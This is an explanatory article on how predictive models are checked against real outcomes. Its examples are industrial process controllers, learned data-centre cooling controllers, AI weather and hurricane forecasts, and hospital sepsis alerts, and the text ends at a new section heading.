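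Model predictive control adds a forecast, which the controller makes using a model of how the plant responds to each valve. Engineers usually fit this model to records of small test moves. About every minute, the controller calculates the series of valve moves that should bring the plant closest to its targets without breaking any limits. It makes only the first move, then takes new readings and calculates the whole series again. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) dates Shell's first use of its version to 1973. The method is still most widely accepted in refineries and chemical plants, according to Badgwell and Qin's *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*.

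Plants adopted predictive control largely to make more money. Suppose a reactor produces more the hotter it runs, but must stay below 185°C. If its temperature swings by three degrees either way, operators have to aim for 182°C. If better control cuts the swings to one degree, they can aim for 184°C and sell the extra output. An inaccurate forecast costs the plant money directly, so the company has good reason to check its forecasts.

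### Checking a forecast against the next reading

Most of the commercial controllers that Qin and Badgwell surveyed correct themselves in the same way. At each step the controller calculates

gap = reading − model's forecast

and adds the gap to its later forecasts until a new reading replaces it. This amounts to assuming that whatever pushed the reading away from the forecast will carry on unchanged.

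For example, a reactor that should run at 180°C reads 182.0°C with its coolant valve 40% open. According to the model, each extra percentage point of opening lowers the temperature by 0.5°C within five minutes, so the controller opens the valve to 44% and forecasts 180.0°C. The next reading is 180.4°C. The controller adds the 0.4°C gap to its forecast and opens the valve another 0.8 points to remove it.

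| Time | Valve | Model alone | Forecast with correction | Reading | Gap (reading − model alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 44.0% | 180.0°C | 180.0°C | 180.4°C | +0.4°C |
| 10:10 | 44.8% | 179.6°C | 180.0°C | 180.2°C | +0.6°C |
| 10:15 | 45.2% | 179.4°C | 180.0°C | 179.7°C | +0.3°C |

Once the correction starts, the forecasts miss by 0.2°C in one direction and 0.3°C in the other, which looks like ordinary noise. The model's uncorrected forecasts are too low every time. An operator who watches only the temperature would see a reactor close to its target and have no reason to suspect the model.

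Engineers can find the fault with a control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s. They plot the gaps between predicted and measured temperatures over time and draw limits three standard deviations either side of zero. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.3°C when the model was new, the limits are ±0.9°C, and a sound model's gaps fall outside them by chance about once in 370 readings. If the average gap shifts to 0.4°C, only about one reading in twenty falls outside the limits. Averaging each hour's 12 readings makes the chart more sensitive, because it cuts the noise to 0.3 ÷ √12, or 0.087°C, and narrows the limits to ±0.26°C. With the same shift, the hourly average falls outside the limits in about 19 hours out of 20, while false alarms occur about once in 15 days.

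These figures assume that the gaps are independent of one another. In a real plant, a warm batch of feed can push a dozen readings in the same direction, much as a recession causes many borrowers to default at once, so engineers have to set wider limits.

The chart shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. Mineral scale may have built up on the cooling surface, or the thermometer may have started reading 0.4°C too high. In the second case the correction does harm, because the controller cools a reactor that was already on target. The true temperature settles at 179.6°C while the screen shows 180.0°C. Qin and Badgwell found that the products they surveyed generally failed to detect sensors drifting within their normal range. A second thermometer would reveal the drift.

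If a less important sensor fails completely, two of the products replace the missing reading with the model's own forecast, so the gap between forecast and reading is always zero, however wrong the model is. If a critical sensor fails, both products switch the controller off immediately.

Someone still has to deal with a prediction error once it is visible. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a Japanese survey in which 33% of users named responding to worsening performance as a major problem. Raw materials and equipment change, and the experts who set up a controller have often moved on. The paper also describes unclear responsibility for monitoring and no standard way to do it.

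### Learned controllers in cooling systems

Engineers can inspect a traditional control model, which may describe each valve's effect by only its delay, speed and size. Some newer controllers use neural networks trained on the plant's records. Data centre cooling is a natural place to try them, because meters record energy use continuously and cooling uses 30% to 40% of the electricity in a typical large centre.

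*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early system used in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the selected settings to the local control system. Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. These savings were measured against the sites' performance before the AI took over, so they could include the effects of other changes made in the meantime.

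A later project by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane had a stronger design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month tests of a controller at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. It alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

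Trane's rules were a fair baseline because the team had tuned them before the test. The controller stayed within the temperature and flow limits about as often as the rules did, and both sometimes broke limits that the team had set too tightly. The tests ran while the seasons were changing, and savings were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, when the machines had little spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

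Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in a commercial data centre in China. It set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' was 14% to 21% lower than with the existing PID controllers, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded its temperature limit.

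The percentages refer to a small part of the electricity bill. In one room, the air units used energy equal to 4.3% of the servers' consumption under PID control and 3.4% at best under the learned controller. The learned controller saved energy by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly wider. This can add a little work for the chillers elsewhere in the building, which the ratio does not include. The baseline came from selected hours in May, while the best results came from November.

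### Why an accurate forecast can still be useless for control

Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which tended to repeat the same settings. A network trained on these records could predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling, and it often ignored the settings completely. It had therefore not learned how changing the settings would affect energy use, which a controller must predict to choose between them. Checking its forecasts against the next reading would not have revealed this flaw.

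The team therefore tested the model's predictions for hypothetical changes. At low demand, for example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one. The team took a recorded moment with two chillers on, had the model predict energy use with only one, and compared the prediction with the pattern in the data and the advice of cooling engineers. A few dozen such tests became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model. The team also trained only on data from the learned controller because it had tried more settings than the rules, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data. That controller tried a promising but uncertain option 5% of the time.

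Readings arrive within minutes, but only for the setting the controller chose. A lender similarly has no repayment records for applicants it refused, though a plant can fill this gap at lower cost by trying another setting within safe limits. Research papers seldom report such tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that researchers rarely connect a forecast's accuracy with the energy it saves.

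### A distillation column in Japan

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. Conventional automation could not keep the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, and the control-equipment company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 conference talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura about what happened next.

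For six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then ran the valves on its own for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. It resumed after a maintenance shutdown and has now been in use for more than four years.

In a joint announcement (Yokogawa, 2023), ENEOS and Yokogawa reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with what the plant had used to hold the liquid level under manual control. No test alternated between the AI and the operators, so this figure is weaker evidence than the cooling trials provide, even though the AI has run for much longer. Yokogawa also sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage. Yokogawa's accounts seem to differ on how well the controller handled the shutdown. According to the announcement, the same model stayed in use after changes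 to the plant, but according to a later customer story on Yokogawa's website, a new version started up in April 2022.

### Limits and fallbacks

All of these projects restricted what the learned controller could do. Luo and colleagues gave theirs 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the results, such as water temperature. The software could always stay within the limits on settings, but it could only predict whether a setting would break a limit on results within the next 15 minutes. Ten neural networks made that prediction, and the controller kept a wider safety margin when their predictions differed more. If the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or found no permissible setting, the building automatically returned to the rule-based controller. Staff at either company could also switch it off, but only Trane could turn it back on.

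Google's data centres checked each instruction twice, first against the operators' list of limits and then in the local control system. In Yokkaichi, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdown systems stayed active, and the AI worked within fixed rules. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The Chinese data centre introduced its controller on 4 of a room's 11 cooling units, then on 6, and eventually on all 11.

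### Where the same plant waits for an answer

Measuring the purity of a chemical or the strength of a plastic often takes a laboratory test, and a plant may test only a few samples a day. Between tests, engineers use an inferential model to estimate quality from temperatures and pressures. Forbes and colleagues explain that the laboratory result then corrects the estimate, just as a thermometer reading corrects a temperature forecast.

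The laboratory's correction comes much later. At three samples a day, it takes four days to get the 12 comparisons that took an hour on the reactor's control chart. Each result describes the product when it was sampled, so engineers have to compare it with the estimate from that moment, not the latest one. One bad sample can distort every estimate for the next eight hours, and if the controller uses those estimates, it will adjust a process that was running well.

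Rare accidents are even harder to learn about. By the rule of three, the 2,000 hours without overheating in the Chinese data centre are compatible with one incident about every four weeks. Designers would need about 30,000 plant-years without a dangerous leak to show from experience that one happens less than once in 10,000 years.

Engineers can provoke some dangerous conditions on purpose, for example by feeding a false high-pressure signal into a safety system to see whether the valve closes. Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could run an experiment that would not have been acceptable at the commercial data centre. They set a stricter temperature limit than the commercial site used. In six-hour runs, two other learned methods saved energy but let the air get too warm, while theirs stayed within the limit.

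Predictive maintenance forecasts when a machine part will fail so that staff can replace it first, but replacing the part can make the forecast impossible to check. Suppose a model flags 40 of 500 pump bearings as likely to fail within three months. If staff replace all 40 and five of the other 460 fail in that time, they know the model missed five failures, but not how many of the 40 would have failed. Doctors face the same difficulty when they treat a patient whom a model has flagged as high-risk.

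Staff can examine the old bearings for wear, but wear is only a proxy for failure, and a badly worn bearing might have lasted another year. A better test is to leave a few randomly chosen flagged bearings in place, which is reasonable only where a failure would be cheap and safe. Predictions of gradual faults are easier to check. Dirt and mineral scale reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once, so the energy meter shows how much energy the cleaning saves.

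### Readings and the off switch

Many plants already measure how much operators rely on their controllers. Forbes and colleagues list the service factor, the share of time a controller is switched on, among the widely used indicators. They report that operators may turn off a controller whenever they do not understand what it is doing, and sometimes leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand all responsibility to the controller and blame it for every problem.

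A controller can lose operators' trust even when it is right. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine where steam pressure in two drying sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. When one steam supply reaches its limit, the controller lets the first moisture reading fall below its target so that the second can come closer to its own. To an operator used to two separate loops, this can look like an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's forecasts and the limits it has reached, so that they can see where it is heading and why. The co-authors from Saudi Aramco, which runs more than 100 such controllers, say from professional experience, not measured results, that sites use them more where operators have had basic training and talk regularly with engineers.

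In Yokogawa's interviews, *"A world's first" is now routine*, one member of the Yokkaichi team recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. The plant was running well, but the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff said they had "no worries at all" about AI controlling a plant, because the plant had safety instruments and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. Staff now describe the AI as 100% reliable. Yokogawa published these interviews to promote its product, and the team had won a company award for the project, so the sample is unlikely to include sceptics.

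Experience with the readings probably mattered too. The data centre in China let the learned controller run more cooling units only after that controller had worked on a few. Google's operators used a version that only gave advice, then asked for automatic control because carrying out the advice took too much effort. In Control Engineering's *Trust and reliability are crucial for AI in industrial applications*, Dominik Boesl, an executive at the robotics company Micropsi Industries, says, "People have to have the perception that they are in control." This is his opinion, and he gives no survey data.

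These accounts cannot show whether fast readings or the ability to switch off the controller matters more, because the plants had both. Being able to switch a controller off makes it reasonable to try one before much evidence exists, since operators can stop a mistake before it becomes expensive. But they have to notice the mistake first. When a thermometer has drifted or the next laboratory result is eight hours away, the screen looks normal and operators have no reason to switch the controller off.

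## Weather forecasting: new models checked by an old system

Weather services learn within hours or days whether a forecast was right. Refineries learn sooner, but weather records don't have the gaps that a lender's do, because weather stations record the temperature every day, whatever the forecast was. Forecasts also don't change the weather. AI weather models became competitive only in 2022, yet by the end of 2025 major weather centres in Europe and the United States were running them every day. The centres could adopt them that quickly because they already had a decades-old system for checking forecasts.

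### How forecasters keep score

While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours. It gives the position of the storm's centre and the speed of its strongest winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff compare each forecast after the season with the "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength that analysts make later, with all the available data and no deadline. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. Staff score the models that forecasters consult in the same way and on the same set of forecasts, so no model can score better by skipping difficult storms. The National Hurricane Center (2026) also publishes its individual forecast errors for the Atlantic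 since 1970.

Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so staff also calculate

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses a storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but not the atmosphere around it. In 2025, the baseline's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic missed by an average of 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast missed by 81.4, an error 72% smaller, which gives it a skill of 72%.

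The storm records used to check forecasts can change after the first comparison. According to *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, the UK Met Office first uses the storm positions that regional centres send out in real time, and later obtains the best tracks, which are the reviewed records. Tropical Storm Fay came very close to hurricane strength in September 2026, and McNoldy (2026), in *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season*, points to two satellite measurements of hurricane-force winds. If the US National Hurricane Center upgrades Fay in its review, the official count of Atlantic hurricanes that year will rise from one to two.

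### The Brier score

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain needs a different kind of score, because neither a wet day nor a dry one proves it wrong. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The table shows the scores for five days of forecasts and for a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 40% of days at that time of year, and so forecasts 40% every day.

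| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | Rain | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | 10% | Dry | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Wednesday | 30% | Dry | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Thursday | 60% | Rain | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Friday | 0% | Dry | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The Brier skill score compares the two averages and comes to 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.24, or 75%. Five days are far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, but a weather service collects thousands of such comparisons a year.

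Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while announcing 100% gives 0.30 and announcing 50% gives 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For a quantity such as temperature, they use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

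### Reliability diagrams

A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. A reliability diagram checks calibration directly. The analyst groups the forecasts by their stated probability, then plots that probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Points above it mean the event happened more often than forecast. A second line usually shows how many forecasts are in each group, because a group of ten can land far from the diagonal by luck.

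NHC draws these diagrams for its forecasters' own judgements. Every six hours, they estimate the chance, in steps of ten percentage points, that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities closely matched how often cyclones formed, though they were slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30%. The 664 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because a disturbance that lasts a week produces more than twenty forecasts but only one outcome.

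### From the first papers to daily use

Physics-based models start from the current state of the atmosphere and use a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern it. AI models start from the same state but use relationships learned from reanalysis data, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Researchers can also use reanalysis data to backtest a new model on years left out of its training data. An AI model needs only minutes on one graphics chip to make a forecast, so testing it on a full year takes little computing.

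The researcher Ryan Keisler, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Huawei published early papers with strong results from AI weather models in 2022. On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation beside its physics-based model. On 1 July it added an ensemble version, which makes many slightly different forecasts so that users can see how uncertain the outcome is.

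ECMWF (2025) announced at the launch that AIFS was up to 20% better on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. In the later yearly review, *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier reported smaller gains, with AIFS errors typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics model several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, which makes an AIFS forecast as good as a physics-based one made half a day to a day later. AIFS also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better, but its storms were too weak.

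ECMWF evaluated its own model, but it publishes the statistics, and the national weather services that use its forecasts review them every year. In October 2025 their committee welcomed the new system and praised the information ECMWF had provided to help users build trust. It also noted that the skill of AIFS and several similar AI models had declined slightly over the previous 12 months, which a single test at launch would not have shown.

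The US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), followed in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), early tests of its AI ensemble showed useful skill 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics ensemble. A third system combines the two and did better than either. Physics and AI models make different kinds of errors, which can offset each other when the forecasts are averaged. If one model puts a storm 40 miles too far west and the other 20 miles too far east, the average is 10 miles too far west.

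### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

NHC first used AI models in live forecasting in the 2025 season. One came from Google DeepMind, whose engineers worked on it with NHC scientists and Colorado State University (Michigan Public, 2025). Cangialosi and colleagues give these average track errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km).

| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
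|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

DeepMind's three-day error was 35% smaller than the European physics model's and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. At five days, the three errors were within about six miles of one another, too close to rank from 59 forecasts. The US model's poor five-day average is largely due to Hurricane Melissa. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means* quotes a meteorologist who put the model's average five-day error for that storm at over 500 miles, because it kept forecasting a turn out to sea that never happened.

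DeepMind's model also predicted wind speed well, which global physics models do badly. Its average error three days ahead was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's. The US physics model's average error was 25.8 knots, and the European model's was 29.6, only slightly below the baseline's 31.0.

Only preliminary figures are available for 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores for the Atlantic and Pacific combined up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, and the two were about level on wind speed. Few of these cases can have been strong Atlantic storms. NOAA, NHC's parent agency, counted only one Atlantic hurricane in the whole season, against an average of seven (*Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

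That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the weather company HurriLab. The European and American physics ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. This was a striking success, but a single storm is a limited test. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, led NHC's adoption of AI models before he left to start the company. While still at NHC, he cautioned in the National Weather Service interview against judging a tool by a single success or failure.

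### Record-breaking heat

AI models that learn from past weather might fail when the weather does something new. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken, and by how much, compared with physics-based models. In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this study, like most earlier ones, had compared two different kinds of forecast.

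The way engineers train AI models that give a single forecast can stop those models from predicting records. Suppose a heatwave is equally likely to peak at 36°C or 40°C, depending on when the wind changes. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 38°C, because that gives the smallest expected error. If the local record is 39°C, this model will not forecast a new one. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible course of events, so about half the time it would forecast 40°C. The useful forecast is a 50% chance of a record, which neither the AI model nor the single physics run provides.

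Wessel and colleagues also criticised how Zhang and colleagues measured errors. Looking only at days when a record was broken favours any model that tends to forecast temperatures that are too high. Someone who forecast a record every day would score very well on those days, and the false alarms on other days would not count.

Wessel and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble over all land areas in 2022. They counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Three days ahead, the Brier scores of two AI ensembles on records were 24% and 21% better than those of the physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, as happened in a forecast for London on 19 July 2022. For the AI ensembles, the figure was between 9% and 21%.

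Many weather services correct raw physics forecasts statistically before publishing them. In this study, the correction cut the share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, as low as the AI models' share. But the corrected ensemble forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they happened, while the better AI model's forecast rate was within about 3% of the true rate.

This is a convincing answer on heat, but it covers only one year, which holds few separate heatwaves. Some of the records were also harmless, since an unusually mild January night can set one. The study did not test wind, so it does not answer Zhang and colleagues' finding on wind records. The original warning also still applies to anyone who uses a single AI forecast of the kind they tested, because such forecasts smooth out extremes by design.

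### Rare storms, sparse data and local damage

Hurricanes are most dangerous when they strengthen quickly just before landfall. NHC defines rapid intensification as an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's strongest winds within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues counted 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, an unusually high share of the season. Errors in official wind forecasts made 60 hours or more ahead were 40% to 50% above their five-year average. For rapid intensification episodes over the past three seasons, the official forecasts were better than the models at nearly every lead time. DeepMind's model has only been in use since 2025, so it has no comparable record yet.

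ECMWF's AI system is known to forecast storms as weaker than they are. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI model that learns and corrects the first model's errors. On 2025 storms held out of the training data, the corrected forecasts were about as good as the leading alternatives. Lowry notes that the correction applies only to the single forecast and not yet to the ensemble, which professional forecasters prefer.

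Data are also scarcer in some places than in others. NHC's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect, probably because aircraft are flying into the storm at those times. Much of the Atlantic has too few measurements to check thoroughly how far a storm's damaging winds extend. In the heat study, the better AI model beat the physics ensemble almost everywhere except in part of western Central Africa.

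Forecasts are harder to check where there are few weather instruments. Wessel and colleagues scored the models mainly against ECMWF's own analysis, which combines observations with a physics model's short-range forecast. Where observations are sparse, the analysis depends more on the physics model. If the analysis is too warm on still nights, an AI model trained on such analyses may be too warm in the same way, and the error will not lower its score. The researchers found that station observations confirmed their main results, but this check is weak in places with hardly any stations.

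Even a well-verified forecast may lack the information a town needs. AIFS divides the world into cells about 31 km across, compared with 9 km for ECMWF's physics model, so a thunderstorm that floods one valley can fit inside a single cell. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still describes the physics model as indispensable for fine detail. Scores for hurricane track and wind also don't measure flooding or storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Deaths and damage are a poor check on forecasts because they depend on who heeded the warning.

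### What forecasters do with the scores

Many hurricane forecasters rely on AI models that make them uneasy. McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told the radio network NPR that he was "a little uncomfortable" with not knowing why the models get the right answer (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the National Hurricane Center, said in the same report, "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong." He also called DeepMind's model the best computer model that forecasters had ever seen. Forecasters' confidence in it comes from its track record, and their confidence differs by task. Lowry trusts DeepMind's model on hurricane tracks but tells readers to be wary of the European AI ensembles on wind speed.

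NHC tested the new tools with its partners before using them, and Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as a time of "learning and building trust". Its forecasters then blended AI models with physics-based ones. This caution made some forecasts less accurate, since copying DeepMind's track in 2025 would have beaten the official three-day forecast by 18%. Forecasters could not have known that in June, when the model had no live record, and backtests by a model's own developers are weaker evidence than live results.

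In 2026 forecasters had a full season of scores, and the official track forecast was still behind, partly because NHC wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Models can shift sharply from one run to the next. DeepMind's did so before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, although it had the smallest track errors. Officials who have to order an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours, so forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts.

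Hogsett urged the public to follow the official forecast, arguing that it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. The claim about consistency is well supported. The claim about skill was true over the three seasons to 2025 for models available throughout that period. In 2025, however, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones up to three days ahead in the Atlantic and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific, according to NHC's own figures.

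All these views come from professionals who read the verification tables. People who follow an NHC forecast rely partly on AI, whatever they think of it, because the forecasters used AI models to prepare it. Their decision to follow the forecast is evidence of trust in the agency, not in the models.

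## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: treatment changes the outcome

Unlike weather services, hospitals make predictions to change the outcome. They learn within hours or days how a patient fares, but sepsis alerts are still hard to check because doctors disagree about what counts as sepsis and because treatment can prevent the outcome an alert predicted.

### A disease without an agreed starting time

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. No single laboratory test confirms sepsis, so researchers write rules that search a patient's electronic record for signs of infection and failing organs.

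In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three such rules to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in the north-eastern United States, and compared each rule with the same scores from one prediction model.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research | Hospital quality reports | Public health statistics |
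| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Model's AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Alerts that proved right | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The last row uses the alert level that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. The same score for the same patient can produce a correct alert under one definition and a false alarm under another.

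Two teams can also use the same definition of sepsis but date its onset differently. Sepsis-3 requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes), and the patient's organ function to have worsened by a set amount. Dutta and colleagues date onset from the first culture or antibiotic. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, date it from when the patient meets the whole definition, which makes the same alert look earlier.

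Neither time necessarily matches the moment when a doctor would act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted this onset perfectly five hours ahead would therefore alert them, on average, two hours after they would have started treatment.

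Doctors' orders help determine which patients are labeled as having sepsis. If a patient has sepsis but nobody suspects it and orders tests or antibiotics, the case doesn't count under Sepsis-3, and missing it doesn't lower the model's score.

### How treatment hides whether an alert was right

Two patients might both trigger sepsis alerts at 2 p.m. One has an infection that would damage her kidneys by evening if untreated. The other is dehydrated after an operation and needs only fluids. A doctor gives both of them antibiotics and fluids at 3 p.m., and by morning both are well. Because neither patient's organs failed, neither meets the definition of sepsis, and the database records both alerts as false alarms, even though the first patient's alert may have saved her life.

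The effect on a model's statistics can be large. In the table below, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 30 of those patients and 10 of the other 900 would develop sepsis.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents 12 cases | Treatment prevents all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 10 | 10 | 10 |
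| Alerts that look right | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Sepsis cases that the model seems to catch | 75% | 64% | 0% |

When treatment prevents sepsis in patients the model flagged, its correct alerts look like false alarms, so the model appears less accurate as treatment improves. A hospital that judged the model by whether flagged patients developed sepsis would switch off a system even if its alerts had led staff to prevent every case it flagged.

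An alert can also prompt treatment that makes a false prediction look correct. If the dehydrated patient's kidneys had already worsened, an alert might lead a cautious doctor to order a culture and a course of antibiotics. The record would then meet the Sepsis-3 definition even though the patient never had an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but prevented cases and falsely labelled ones could have offset each other.

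Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by running their model silently. It scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores. A silent test is the cleanest way to measure a model's accuracy, but it is only possible until the hospital starts using the alerts. During the test, doctors also continued to treat patients they suspected had sepsis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

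Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, and in 2018 it added a sepsis model to that software. The model was a logistic regression, the kind of formula many banks use for credit scores, and it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

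In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.50 expected from chance.

Michigan's hospitals sent an alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that level the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. The most valuable alerts were the 183 for patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

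Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

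Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Hospitals write billing codes to get paid, and the codes give little information about when an illness began, so an alert that comes after the doctor's diagnosis can still look like a successful prediction.

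### What the model knew before doctors acted

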